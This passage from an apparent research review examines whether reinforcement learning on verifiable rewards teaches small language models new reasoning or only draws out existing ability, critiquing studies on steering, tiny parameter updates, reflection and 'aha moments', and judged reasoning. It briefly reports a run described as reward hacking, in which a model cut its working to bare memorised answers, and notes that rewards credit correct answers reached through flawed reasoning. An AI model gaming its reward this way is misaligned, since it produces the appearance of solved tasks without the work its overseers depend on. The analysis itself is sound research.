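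The longer run is only slightly more convincing. If it used the same 120 questions, lenient accuracy rose from 36 correct answers to 49. If the two scores are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the gain is about −1 to 23 points, though a paired comparison could narrow it. Du and colleagues describe continuing from the plateau but label the earlier score as the base model's, so the 10.8-point gain may include what the model learned in the short run.

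Five further runs give some support for a small, real gain on easy problems. They used different training problems, and one used a different algorithm. Lenient accuracy on GSM8K rose in all five, by 1 to 10 points. On the harder MATH-500, the changes ranged from −2 to +4 points. All five gains on GSM8K are calculated from the same measurement of the starting model, so if that score happened to be low, they would all be too high.

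The lower bound on real improvement that Hübotter and colleagues derived is no help here. For the short run it gives

$$0.175 - \frac{0.050}{0.092} \approx -0.37$$

Only about 11 of the starting model's 120 outputs were well-formed, and six of those were correct. The bound therefore allows for the starting model having solved 54% of all the problems, although the lenient extractor found correct answers to only 27.5%. Even for the longer run, the bound is negative, at about −0.05. Negative bounds are uninformative, and they are unsurprising with so few well-formed outputs from the starting model.

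Evidence from other models is mixed. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) followed OLMo-2-1B through all 13 of its RLVR checkpoints on school arithmetic. The model's internal representations of reasoning errors stayed flat at the steps where errors occur, and the only detectable change was at the final answer token. That agrees with Du and colleagues' account of the short run, though again in one small model on one easy task. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026), by contrast, found a gain in mathematics of about 30 percentage points in the share of problems solved within 32 tries. Five scoring methods applied to the same saved outputs differed by at most 1.1 points for any checkpoint, so a change of answer format cannot explain much of that gain.

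### Adding and removing features

Drift shows that features changed along with the scores, but not that they caused the scores to change. To test for cause, Du and colleagues steered the starting model by adding the directions of the strengthened features, multiplied by a dose, to its activations as it wrote. At a dose of 10, without any training, strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 19.2% and well-formed answers from 9.2% to 60.0%, both slightly above the trained model's results. Random directions did not have the same effect, and at a dose of 20 the model produced almost nothing correct.

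According to the abstract, steering recovers around 80% of the training gain, but these numbers imply more than 100% on both measures. Du and colleagues also tried four doses and highlighted the best, which slightly favours steering. Still, the same push at every token can reproduce the whole format gain of the short run. This is strong evidence that the model could already do the arithmetic behind the newly counted answers.

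They also looked for features that do the arithmetic. They selected a small set by several criteria, including activity in the starting model's rare correct answers, and removed it from the trained model. Lenient accuracy fell from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K and from 20.8% to 11.7% on MATH-500. In other runs the drop on GSM8K was 30 points or more, so its size is uncertain. Removing a comparable set of formatting features changed accuracy by less than a point, and removing the arithmetic set barely affected scores on tests of logic and general knowledge. The trained model evidently needs the arithmetic features, but the starting model used them too, so the result does not show that training created them.

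Steering with the arithmetic features worked much less well. Holding them at a fixed strength in the starting model recovered only 6 of about 34 points. Du and colleagues found that the features stayed active while the trained model was writing but faded in the starting model, and suggest that reasoning depends on a computation the model has to sustain. The features could also have faded because the starting model had begun producing text that involved no arithmetic. In a related base model, some of the features that training weakened fired on garbled characters, stray code and runaway blank lines.

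### Worked examples, repeated tries and a collapse

Showing the starting model a few solved problems is a cheaper test of elicitation. These are the results of a separate comparison under an official evaluation protocol, in percentages:

| Model and prompt | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, question only | 39.6 | 36.0 |
| Starting model, with solved examples | 74.8 | 45.2 |
| Trained model, question only | 76.0 | 61.4 |
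| Trained model, with solved examples | 73.2 | 45.0 |

On GSM8K, the examples in the prompt raised the starting model's score almost as much as training did. On MATH-500, they recovered only 9 of the 25 points gained in training, but they also cut the trained model's score by 16 points, to the level of the starting model. They were evidently bad examples for those problems, so this comparison can't show how much of the remaining gap is new ability.

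Du and colleagues then tested whether the base model could already solve problems that training appeared to fix. Using a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they found 29 GSM8K problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most probable token, and that the trained model got right. They sampled 64 answers to each from the base model. It solved all 29 at least once, and its average accuracy on a single try was 23.5%, which is too high for lucky guessing. A few problems had only one or two correct answers among the 64, which might be luck. The result is good evidence of elicitation on easy problems, although 29 successes out of 29 are still compatible with the base model being unable to solve about one such problem in ten. The result is not evidence about problems that the base model never solves.

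Another run shows why the test questions should be separate from the training questions. As training went on, the model's responses to its training prompts shrank from 205 tokens to 9, until it wrote only a tagged answer with no working. Du and colleagues call this reward hacking. The reward stayed high, so the model had probably memorised many of the answers. The same checkpoints still wrote solutions of normal length on GSM8K and MATH-500, and the arithmetic features were still active. Measuring response length only on the training prompts would have wrongly suggested that the model had lost its ability to reason.

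### Thirteen numbers

A different way to ask what training added is to look at how much of the model it has to alter. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tried to make the alteration as small as possible. They froze all of a model's own weights and added to each weight matrix $W$ a correction that depends on a handful of trainable numbers $v_1, \dots, v_u$:

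$$W_{\text{new}} = W + U\Sigma M V^\top, \qquad M = v_1P_1 + \dots + v_uP_u$$

The matrices $U$, $\Sigma$ and $V$ come from $W$ and capture the directions in which it acts most strongly. Each $P_i$ is a fixed random matrix, and many layers can share the same numbers $v_i$. Morris and colleagues call the method TinyLoRA, and its smallest version has a single trainable number for the entire model.

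With 13 trainable numbers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% on GSM8K after GRPO. Morris and colleagues give the untrained model's score as 76%, which makes the gain 15 points. In a later table, however, the same untrained model scores 88.2%, and the version with 13 trained numbers gains only 3.6 points. The harder tests are more informative. These are the scores after training on competition problems, in percentages:

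| Trained parameters | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

Thirteen numbers recovered about two-thirds of the average gain from full training, and 196 recovered 87%. Morris and colleagues took the first and last rows from the SimpleRL-Zoo paper, so some of the difference between rows may come from the test set-up. At 16 bits each, 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, which is enough for the sentence "write out all of the steps" but not for a method for competition mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge it needs and only its style has to change, for example towards longer answers.

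The result is weaker for other starting models. On the 3-billion-parameter version, training 16 numbers recovered only 29% of the gain. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has had no instruction tuning, training 196 numbers also recovered 29%, and the MATH-500 score fell slightly. Training 392 numbers recovered 70%. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models, and Morris and colleagues note that Qwen's original training may have included similar problems. The strongest results come from a model that had already learned to answer mathematics questions and had the least left to learn.

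Even when researchers train every weight, the weights seem to change in a simple way. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) found that one fixed pattern of change, scaled up as training goes on, closely reproduces the later checkpoints. Models made by extending the early part of that path in a straight line, without further training, matched or beat fully trained models on competition problems. This is consistent with late training mostly doing more of what early training did. But *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026), which also found nearly straight paths, attributes them mainly to noise in the training signal. If that is right, the straightness comes from the training method and may appear whatever the model is learning.

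### A few tokens in every hundred

Training also changes few of a model's word choices. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) had starting models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters answer MATH-500 problems, then checked at every token whether the trained version preferred a different one. It did at 1% to 4% of positions. At those positions, its preferred token was nearly always among the starting model's five most probable, and ranked about second on average. The disagreements clustered where the starting model was least certain, with its probability spread over several tokens.

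Akgül and colleagues then let the starting model write, but swapped in the trained model's preferred token wherever the two disagreed. Both models always chose their most probable token, so this procedure reproduces the text that the trained model would have written. The accuracy therefore matched the trained model's exactly by design, but they take the match as proof that these few tokens cause the whole gain.

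A second version of the experiment swapped tokens only where the starting model's uncertainty passed a threshold, whether or not the two models disagreed there. This affected 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens. It reproduced the full gain for one 7-billion-parameter pair, came close for another, and recovered part of the gain for the remaining two. The starting model's uncertainty is therefore a good guide to where training matters, but the trained model still had to supply the right token.

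ReasonMaxxer is a cheaper method that does not need the reinforcement-trained model. The starting model answers each of 150 problems 20 times, and the method keeps 50 problems on which it was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The method then trains a small add-on to the model to favour the uncertain choices that led to right answers and avoid those that led to wrong ones. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, this raised the MATH-500 score from 29.8% to 50.2%, against 49.6% for a model from SimpleRL-Zoo, and cost about $4 instead of $200. This is the paper's best evidence for elicitation, because all the training text came from the starting model's own attempts. However, calling the method free of reinforcement learning is an overstatement, because it weights answers by the same group-based advantage as GRPO, although it does so only once, on a fixed set of answers.

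The starting scores are also suspiciously low. Akgül and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 37.4% on MATH-500, while Hochlehnert and colleagues had found 64.3%. For DeepSeek's distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, the two groups reported 43.6% and 84.9%. ReasonMaxxer raised that model to 66.2%, still well below its score without ReasonMaxxer under better test conditions. The prompt in this case asked for a concise solution, which probably hurt a model that writes at length. Much of the improvement that ReasonMaxxer and full reinforcement learning share may therefore come from fixing format and unfinished answers.

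### New attention heads

Park and colleagues' description of their findings sounds much more like acquisition. They studied attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. For each checkpoint, they estimated which connections inside the model most affect its output on AIME problems and kept the strongest as a "circuit". A head counts as emergent if it is in the trained model's circuit but not the starting model's.

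When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct to imitate written solutions, many new heads joined the circuit and most of them stayed. With GRPO, only a few heads joined, and many dropped out again as the reward rose and fell. The final set was small. Park and colleagues interpret this as a search for a better configuration and conclude that GRPO mainly makes better use of existing knowledge and pathways. Despite the word "emergent", their view of GRPO is close to that of Du and colleagues. (In a Llama model with weaker mathematics, GRPO brought in many more heads, which they tentatively link to broader learning.)

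Emergent heads already exist in the starting model and count as new once their estimated influence passes a threshold. Park and colleagues derived the two circuits from different texts, using each model's own style of opening, such as "To determine" for the starting model and "Okay, so I have this problem" for a reasoning model. Some emergent heads may therefore reflect how the answer begins more than how the model solves the problem.

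Changing the heads' strength didn't clearly show what they do. Park and colleagues took heads that had emerged after 100 steps of GRPO on GSM8K and adjusted the same heads in the starting model. Strengthening them by 30% raised the score on competition problems from 56% to 60%, but halving their strength raised it to 63%. Halving also lowered the AIME 2024 score from 13.3% to 3.3%, a difference of three questions. Their most prominent removal tests used models that DeepSeek had distilled, not models trained with GRPO. Without the reasoning heads, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved one fewer AIME 2024 question, and the 7-billion-parameter model solved four more.

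### Why a small edit is not proof of elicitation

An edit of 26 bytes could not enable a model to multiply if the model had no machinery for multiplying, so a large gain from such a small edit is good evidence that the parts were already there. But this report defines acquisition by what the starting model produces in a large number of tries, which the size of an edit does not measure. For example, a program might count the multiples of 3, the multiples of 5 and the multiples of 15, but multiply the last count by zero before using it. It would give the wrong answer to the divisibility problem every time it ran. Changing the zero to a one would alter only a single number, but the program would then produce a method it had never shown before.

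Small changes in word choice can add up in the same way. At a rate of 2%, the trained model prefers a different token at about ten positions in a 500-token answer. If a solution needs all ten of those tokens and the starting model picks each one 40% of the time, it will find the solution about once in 10,000 tries. At 20% each, it will find it about once in 10 million. The starting model could therefore rank every one of those tokens second and still almost never produce the complete solution, though most real solutions probably need fewer exact choices. The token counts are also incomplete, because Akgül and colleagues compared preferences only along text that the starting model had written. If the trained model had a new method, much of it would appear in text that the starting model never produces.

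A large change to the weights doesn't prove that a model has acquired new reasoning either. Morris and colleagues found that training on written solutions needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger than reinforcement learning to reach the same score. They argue that this is because a reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt, while imitation makes the model absorb the details of each solution, including wording that doesn't affect the answer.

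## What do "wait" and other signs of reflection show?

DeepSeek's best-known evidence that R1-Zero had learned to reason came from the text of its answers, which included an "aha moment" and used words such as "wait" and "check" more often as training went on. Rechecking work can catch mistakes, so the change could be a sign of a new method, but it could also be a stylistic habit that the base model already had.

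### Reflection before any training

Liu and colleagues looked for self-reflection in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the very large base model from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. They gave it 500 competition problems with the R1 template, and a fair number of its answers were self-reflective. In one, the model wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." In another, it wrote "Aha!" before applying a trigonometric identity. Nearly all the smaller base models they tested gave similar answers.

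Reflection did become more frequent in R1-Zero. But its answers to these problems were also about eight times as long as the base model's, and DeepSeek reported only a five- to sevenfold rise in reflective words. If DeepSeek counted words per answer, that is no more than one would expect from a longer text of the same kind. (The two measurements used different questions, so the comparison is rough.)

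To see whether reflection helped, Liu and colleagues took the questions on which R1-Zero had reflected at least once in eight attempts. They sampled 100 answers to each question and compared the accuracy of answers with and without reflection. The reflective answers were more accurate on slightly more than half of the questions and no more accurate on the rest. Differences in difficulty between questions cannot explain this result, because they compared answers to the same question. The questions without a gain may include some that R1-Zero always solved, where reflection could not improve accuracy. Reflection is an unreliable sign of a correct answer, though it may still help on some questions.

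### A million chains of thought

The largest study of reflection in small models is d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026). They used GRPO to train an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B in separate runs on competition mathematics, cryptic crossword clues, and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding blocks to free a car. They tested 20 checkpoints from each run, 50 steps apart, sampling eight answers to every test question at each of four temperatures. Including shorter mathematics runs with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they collected over a million chains of thought.

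They searched these for reasoning shifts, points where a model switches from one approach to another. A program first looked for a cue such as "wait", "hold on" or "I was wrong". GPT-4o then judged whether the plan had changed, and unclear cases counted as no shift.

A shift alone does not make an "aha moment" under their definition, which applies to one problem at one checkpoint $k$. For every earlier checkpoint $i$, it requires

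$$P_i(\text{correct}) < \delta_1 \quad\text{and}\quad P_i(\text{shift}) < \delta_2$$

and at checkpoint $k$ itself

$$P_k(\text{correct} \mid \text{shift}) - P_k(\text{correct}) > \delta_3$$

The model must have consistently failed the problem before, it must hardly ever have shifted approach on it, and its answers with a shift must now be correct more often than its answers overall. Each threshold was usually one eighth. With eight answers per checkpoint, the first two conditions then mean that no earlier checkpoint produced a correct answer or a shift.

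Such moments were very rare. At the highest temperature, even with the first two thresholds doubled, only 92 of 16,000 combinations of mathematics problem and checkpoint qualified. The average gain in those cases was 1.2 points, with a 95% interval from −1.8 to 4.8. Some of this rarity is due to the small samples, because at the rate of shifts measured for mathematics at that temperature, only about one in six groups of eight answers would contain a shift.

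Shifts of any kind were also uncommon, appearing in 6.31% of all the chains of thought. These are the results by model and task, in percentages and percentage points. The last column compares answers to the same problem:

| Model and task | Answers with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Difference on the same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 2.6 | 32.7 | 14.4 | −8.3 |
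| Qwen2.5-1.5B, crosswords | 1.2 | 9.6 | 20.1 | +3.3 (could be chance) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Rush Hour | 14.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 1.5 | 66.1 | 28.2 | −8.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 5.0 | 45.7 | 28.2 | −5.3 |

Shifts did not become more useful as training went on. For the smallest model, the plots show that at every stage, answers with a shift were either about as accurate as answers without one or less accurate. The accompanying regression cannot detect a change over training because it assumes that a shift has the same effect at every checkpoint. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that shifts are symptoms of unstable behaviour rather than a way for the model to correct itself.

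### Why shifted answers might be wrong more often

Their headline comparison pools the smallest model's results on three tasks, and accuracy was 2.6% with a shift and 16.4% without. Most of that difference comes from the pooling, because Rush Hour supplied about 83% of the shifts and the model solved almost no Rush Hour puzzles. If shifts had made no difference to accuracy in any of the three tasks, the pooled figures would still have been about 5% and 16%.

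The results for mathematics alone are more informative, but difficulty distorts them too. A model is more likely to change its approach on a hard problem, which it is also more likely to get wrong. Comparing answers to the same problem cuts the difference from 18 points to 8 for the smallest model, and from 38 to 8 for the 7-billion-parameter model.

Even the remaining 8 points need not mean that shifts do harm, because the model may shift mostly in attempts that are already going wrong. Suppose 70 of 100 attempts at a problem end in the right answer without a shift, while the other 30 go wrong early. The model notices the trouble in 15 of those 30 and changes its approach, which leads to the right answer in three. Accuracy is then 20% with a shift and 82% without, although no shift did any harm. The study's data cannot distinguish this from a case in which shifts ruin good attempts.

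*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) describes a more direct test, which blocks words such as "Wait", "Hmm" and "Alternatively" while a model writes. The paper reports more efficient reasoning with acceptable performance, which suggests that the words themselves are often unnecessary. But the list of words came from a 32-billion-parameter model, and a model that cannot write "wait" may still change its approach without using such a word.

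The study also had limited opportunity to find useful shifts. Training raised the smallest model's mathematics score only from 31% to 35%, and its Rush Hour score stayed near zero, so there was little new ability for shifts to explain. The mathematics prompt set a 750-token limit, which left little room to abandon one approach and complete another. It also included an instruction to repeat the steps if the model spotted an error, and the crossword prompt supplied a "Wait" sentence, so the model may have produced some of the shifts because it was following instructions.

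d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also applied the method to a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. Its answers to mathematics problems were correct 20% of the time when they contained a shift and 54% of the time when they did not. Both scores are far below the 84.9% that Hochlehnert and colleagues measured on the same problems for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate R1, so the test conditions probably held R1 back. It is also unclear how often R1 shifted, because the detailed results give a rate of about 5% but the main text gives no more than 0.25%.

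### Forcing a second look

In a separate experiment, they queried the model again after it had answered, adding the sentence "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." The smallest model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, a gain of 8.41 points, about twice the gain from training. Crossword accuracy rose by 0.45 points, and Rush Hour accuracy barely changed.

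The experiment had no control in which the model got a second pass without being asked to reconsider. The gain may therefore have come from the extra tokens a second pass uses, from a prompt that suited the model better, or from a second chance to finish and format the answer. Chen and colleagues found that unreadable first answers accounted for much of the apparent self-correction in their study. Chance alone cannot explain the gain, because a fresh attempt under identical conditions would turn about as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right, and here 50,574 answers went from wrong to right while 23,500 went the other way.

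It helps to separate the answers that a second look repairs from those it spoils. *Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about videos, does this with three numbers: the accuracy of first answers $a$, the share of wrong first answers that reflection fixes $\rho$, and the share of right ones that it breaks $\delta$. Final accuracy is then

$$a + \rho\,(1-a) - \delta\, a$$

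The counts for the forced second pass on mathematics give these values, in percentages and percentage points:

| Model | First-pass accuracy | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.2 | 23 | 23 | +8.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.1 | 34 | 17 | +6.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.2 | 22 | 37 | −4.2 |

The smallest model was as likely to change a right answer to a wrong one as the reverse. Its accuracy rose because it started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that started above roughly 50% accuracy would have become less accurate. The Llama model did become less accurate, because it was more likely to change a right answer to a wrong one than to correct a wrong answer. Only the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was clearly more likely to correct wrong answers than to spoil right ones, and its sample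 was much smaller.

The second pass helped more when the model was uncertain, mostly because more of those answers were wrong to begin with. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro measured uncertainty by how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens. The second pass raised accuracy by 15.4 points on the most uncertain fifth of mathematics answers and by 5.8 points on the rest, which they take as a sign that reconsidering works best when the model is unsure. But only 20% of the uncertain answers were right at first, compared with 36% of the others. If both groups had the smallest model's overall rates of fixing wrong answers and breaking right ones, the same arithmetic would give gains of about 14 and 7 points.

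### Habits that help a model learn

A behaviour can help a model learn even if the individual answers that contain it are not more accurate. The main evidence comes from Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025). *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* trained two base models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on the Countdown game from *TinyZero*, using the same reinforcement learning method (PPO) for 250 steps. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%.

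They looked for four behaviours in the models' answers. Three were verification, backtracking and setting subgoals, which Zeng and colleagues also counted in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. The fourth was backward chaining, which means working back from the target (for example, to reach 75, looking for a number that divides it).

Before training, Qwen showed all four behaviors more often than Llama. Qwen's scores, answer lengths, verification and backtracking all began to increase around step 30, while Llama showed little verification or backtracking throughout.

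The two models differ in many other ways, so Gandhi and colleagues changed the behaviours directly. They told Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger model, to write Countdown solutions that displayed chosen behaviours, then briefly fine-tuned Llama on those solutions. After this "priming", Llama matched or outperformed Qwen when given the same reinforcement learning. Priming Llama with empty reasoning, or with placeholder text as long as the real solutions, left it at 30% to 35%, so length alone did not produce the improvement.

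Priming Llama with only wrong solutions worked just as well, provided they showed the right behaviours, so the model did not need correct answers to copy. But a wrong Countdown solution can still contain a lot of sound work, such as correct sums, comparisons with the target and decisions to try something else. The experiment separates the effect of showing the method from the effect of showing a correct final answer.

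Because the priming solutions were all for Countdown, the researchers also tried general mathematical text. They selected documents that showed the four behaviours, had a larger Qwen model rewrite them as questions with worked thoughts and answers, and continued Llama's original training on 8.3 million tokens of the result. Reinforcement learning on Countdown then raised Llama's performance to about Qwen's level. A version of Llama trained on the same amount of text with few of the behaviours improved much less. Without this control, the improvement could have been due to other useful traits passed on through the larger Qwen model's rewriting.

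These experiments are stronger evidence of cause than a comparison of shifted and unshifted answers, because the researchers chose which models received the behaviours. But they do not show that reinforcement learning created the behaviours. Llama learned them by imitation, and Gandhi and colleagues say that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviours that already appear in successful attempts. When they primed Llama with all four behaviours, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened the other two. In the terms used here, that is elicitation of the individual behaviours, although a model that combines them over a long search might still reach solutions it never produced before.

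Countdown also favours these habits, because missing the target is a reliable reason to try something else. In a competition problem, a model often has no such signal that its approach is wrong. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also required a cue and a real change of plan, so they would not usually count a move to the next combination of numbers as a shift. Their results are therefore compatible with those on Countdown.

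Reflective text may also teach a model to get its first answer right rather than to correct itself. According to *First Try Matters* (2025), reasoning models rarely change an answer once they have proposed it, and most of the later reflection only confirms it. Training on text rich in reflection still improved accuracy, mainly by making the first answer correct more often.

### Counting words or asking a judge

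All of these results depend on how researchers detect reflection. The easiest method is to count words and phrases from a list, but the count depends heavily on what the list includes. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) includes "wait", which accounted for about 97% of the reflections it detected in DeepSeek-R1's answers. Liu and colleagues left "wait" out because it produced too many false positives. Model families also use different phrases. Qwen2.5 models often write "double-check" or "verify again", while Llama models tend to write "think again", so a short list can make one family look more reflective than another.

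Even a careful word list can count phrases that don't signal reflection. In one answer that Liu and colleagues examined, the model was trying successive values of a number $k$, and "check again" was part of that procedure. A word list also misses reflection that uses none of its words. Early in training in the Countdown experiments, Qwen wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but later it just tried one combination after another until it found the answer. A word count would have shown reflection declining while the model got better at the game.

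A language model acting as a judge can recognise some of these cases, but it also makes mistakes. GPT-4o-mini marked one answer as reflective because the model had looked at 496, found that it was not a multiple of 3, and moved on to 492, which is an ordinary search step. Liu and colleagues therefore counted an answer as reflective only when it contained a listed word and the judge also marked it as reflective. This removes many false alarms but also discards any reflection that doesn't use the listed words.

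The judge's instructions matter too. Liu and colleagues told their judge to count self-reflection "at any level", whereas d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro told theirs to be conservative because "these events are rare". The two studies also counted different things. Liu and colleagues counted the questions for which at least one of eight answers showed reflection, so a model that reflects in 5% of its answers would score about 34% by their method.

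The choice of detector can affect the result, even on the same mathematics answers. Searching for cue words alone flagged 1.2% of the smallest model's answers, and these were 4 percentage points less accurate than the rest. Requiring GPT-4o to confirm a change of plan cut the share to 0.3% and widened the gap to 14 points. By subtraction, answers with a cue but no confirmed change were right about 29% of the time, almost the same as answers with no cue. Most of the "waits" in this model's answers therefore did not reduce accuracy, and apparently did not improve it either. The shares are less dependable, because the main analysis gives 2.2% rather than 0.3% for the same judge, model and temperature.

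Human checks offer only modest support for GPT-4o as a judge. It agreed with the majority of human annotators on 18 of 20 examples, but pairs of annotators agreed with each other only 70% of the time, so people evidently find it hard to say what counts as a change of approach. In another check, annotators found no shifts in 100 answers without a cue word. The true rate in such answers could still be as high as about 3%, which would exceed the overall rate the detector found in mathematics.

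Text alone cannot settle whether a model reconsidered internally. *AhaPro* (2026), a test of language models on picture puzzles, acknowledges that the text may show a change of mind that did not happen inside the model, and that the model may change course internally without writing about it.

### Looking inside the model

*Understanding Aha Moments* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) looked for internal evidence by comparing four models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 with instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models of similar size. The models had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and the tasks were Countdown and logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The distilled models had learned by imitating R1's written answers, so they would have picked up its phrases along with any methods. A difference between the two groups therefore does not show what reinforcement learning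 does to a small model.

The distilled models often began sentences with "Wait" or "Hmm", where the others preferred openings such as "To" or "First". Their reflective sentences also tended to consist of less probable tokens, which suggests that the models wrote them when they were less certain. Yang and colleagues then measured the balance between the two styles at the start of each sentence:

$$\text{RASM} = \log \frac{P_A + \epsilon}{P_R + \epsilon}$$

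Here $P_A$ is the total probability that the model gives to a list of conversational openings, $P_R$ is the total for a list of plain reasoning openings, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The average rose with difficulty in both groups, and in the distilled models it went from negative to positive. The researchers chose the two lists by finding openings that set the groups apart, so a difference between the groups was almost guaranteed. The rise with difficulty is more informative because it means the models' style depends on the problem, though it does not show that the change in style helps them solve it.

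Their boldest claim concerns the models' activations. They grouped activations by puzzle difficulty and found that the groups became more distinct in the later layers of the instruction-tuned Qwen models but less distinct in those of the distilled models. They infer that an aha moment makes hard problems look simpler to the model and simple ones look harder. The evidence for this is very weak. Their separation score runs from −1 to 1, and is near zero when the groups overlap. It went from −0.010 to 0.010 in the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model, and from 0.007 to −0.045 in the distilled one. By this measure, neither model separated easy puzzles from hard ones at any reported layer, so there was almost no distinction that an aha moment could have reduced.

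## Is the written reasoning correct, and does the answer depend on it?

A solution can contain many checks and a correct final answer, yet still reason incorrectly. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AIME 2024. The question concerns rhombuses whose corners lie on a certain hyperbola, and the answer is 480. The base model Qwen2.5-32B reached 480 by wrongly assuming that the rhombus was a square and then misplacing the point where the diagonals cross. Working out the square correctly would have given 960, so the right answer depended on both mistakes.

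RLVR gives a correct answer reached through flawed reasoning the same reward as one that was soundly derived or memorised. *FAPO* (2025) reports that 20% to 40% of several models' correct answers came with flawed reasoning before reinforcement learning. That share shrank during training but did not reach zero. On olympiad-level problems, the share can reach 51.8%, according to an earlier benchmark cited in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025).

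A chain of thought may contain invalid steps, it may be too vague for a reader to work out the answer from it, or the model may not be using it, in which case cutting or changing the text would leave the answer the same. These problems can occur separately. For example, a model that remembers that 53 is the answer to the divisibility problem could write a flawless derivation that played no part in its answer, while one that forgets the overlap may get 47 by depending entirely on its incorrect working.

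### Counting only sound solutions

Because pass@k counts lucky answers as successes, Wen and colleagues proposed CoT-Pass@k, which counts an attempt only if its answer is correct and a judge model finds no error in its chain of thought. If $D$ of $n$ attempts at a problem meet both conditions, then

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-D}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Plain pass@k uses the same formula with the number of correct answers in place of $D$.

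The judge was DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. It checked each chain three times for calculation errors, faulty logic, misused concepts and missing steps. Wen and colleagues reported results under three rules, which required at least one approval, a majority or all three. They also read some difficult cases themselves and repeated the AIME judgements with two other models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. Those judges approved slightly fewer chains, but the pattern was the same.

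The main comparison was between Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning on 17,000 mathematics problems. Both are four times the size of the largest models that count as small here. Each model made 1,024 attempts at every AIME question. These totals come from the per-question counts, using the majority verdict of gpt-oss-120b:

| | AIME 2024, base | AIME 2024, trained | AIME 2025, base | AIME 2025, trained |
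|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a correct answer, out of 30 | 26 | 27 | 23 | 26 |
| Questions with a correct answer and approved reasoning | 15 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Attempts with a correct answer (%) | 8.7 | 50.9 | 3.6 | 36.0 |
| Attempts with a correct answer and approved reasoning (%) | 5.6 | 29.8 | 1.8 | 29.9 |

The base model could correctly answer almost as many questions as the trained model when only the final answer counted, but far fewer when the reasoning also had to be approved. On one 2025 question, ordinary accuracy would show no improvement, because the base model was correct 160 times and the trained model 154 times. However, none of the base model's correct answers had approved reasoning, compared with 136 of the trained model's.

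Training also produced many more correct answers with rejected reasoning. On AIME 2024, these rose from 3% to 21% of attempts, and the share of correct answers with approved reasoning fell from 64% to 58%. That share may have fallen partly because the trained model solved harder questions. The share rose on 11 of the 15 questions for which the base model had at least one approved solution. On AIME 2025, the overall share rose from 49% to 83%.

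Other benchmarks showed less improvement. On MATH-500 and AMC 2023, the base model could already produce approved solutions given enough attempts, either because the problems were easy for it or because it had seen them before. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems, and Wen and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch between those problems and the training problems.

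Wen and colleagues tested only one pair of small models in this way, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B and the distilled DeepSeek model it started from. The two showed no clear gap at large $k$ on either AIME, even with the judge. Wen and colleagues suspect that the distilled model had already learned most of what this kind of training could teach it. Their evidence for better reasoning in mathematics therefore comes from a 32-billion-parameter base model and may not apply to small ones.

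The researchers repeated the DAPO training and judged answers from its checkpoints to see when the improvement appeared. The share of attempts on AIME 2024 with both a correct answer and approved reasoning rose noticeably within the first 20 steps (each step is 16 model updates). After 400 steps, the model answered most of the training questions correctly almost every time, but on the median question about 30% of those correct answers had flawed reasoning. GRPO could do little to fix this, because a group of answers that are all correct provides no training signal.

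Wen and colleagues also trained fresh copies of the base model to imitate solutions from different stages of the run. Copies trained on later solutions were more accurate, and those trained on the finished model's solutions roughly matched its accuracy. This is evidence, independent of the judge, that the solutions improved, but the copies would also have learned the trained model's format and longer answers.

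### How rewarding answers can favour sound steps

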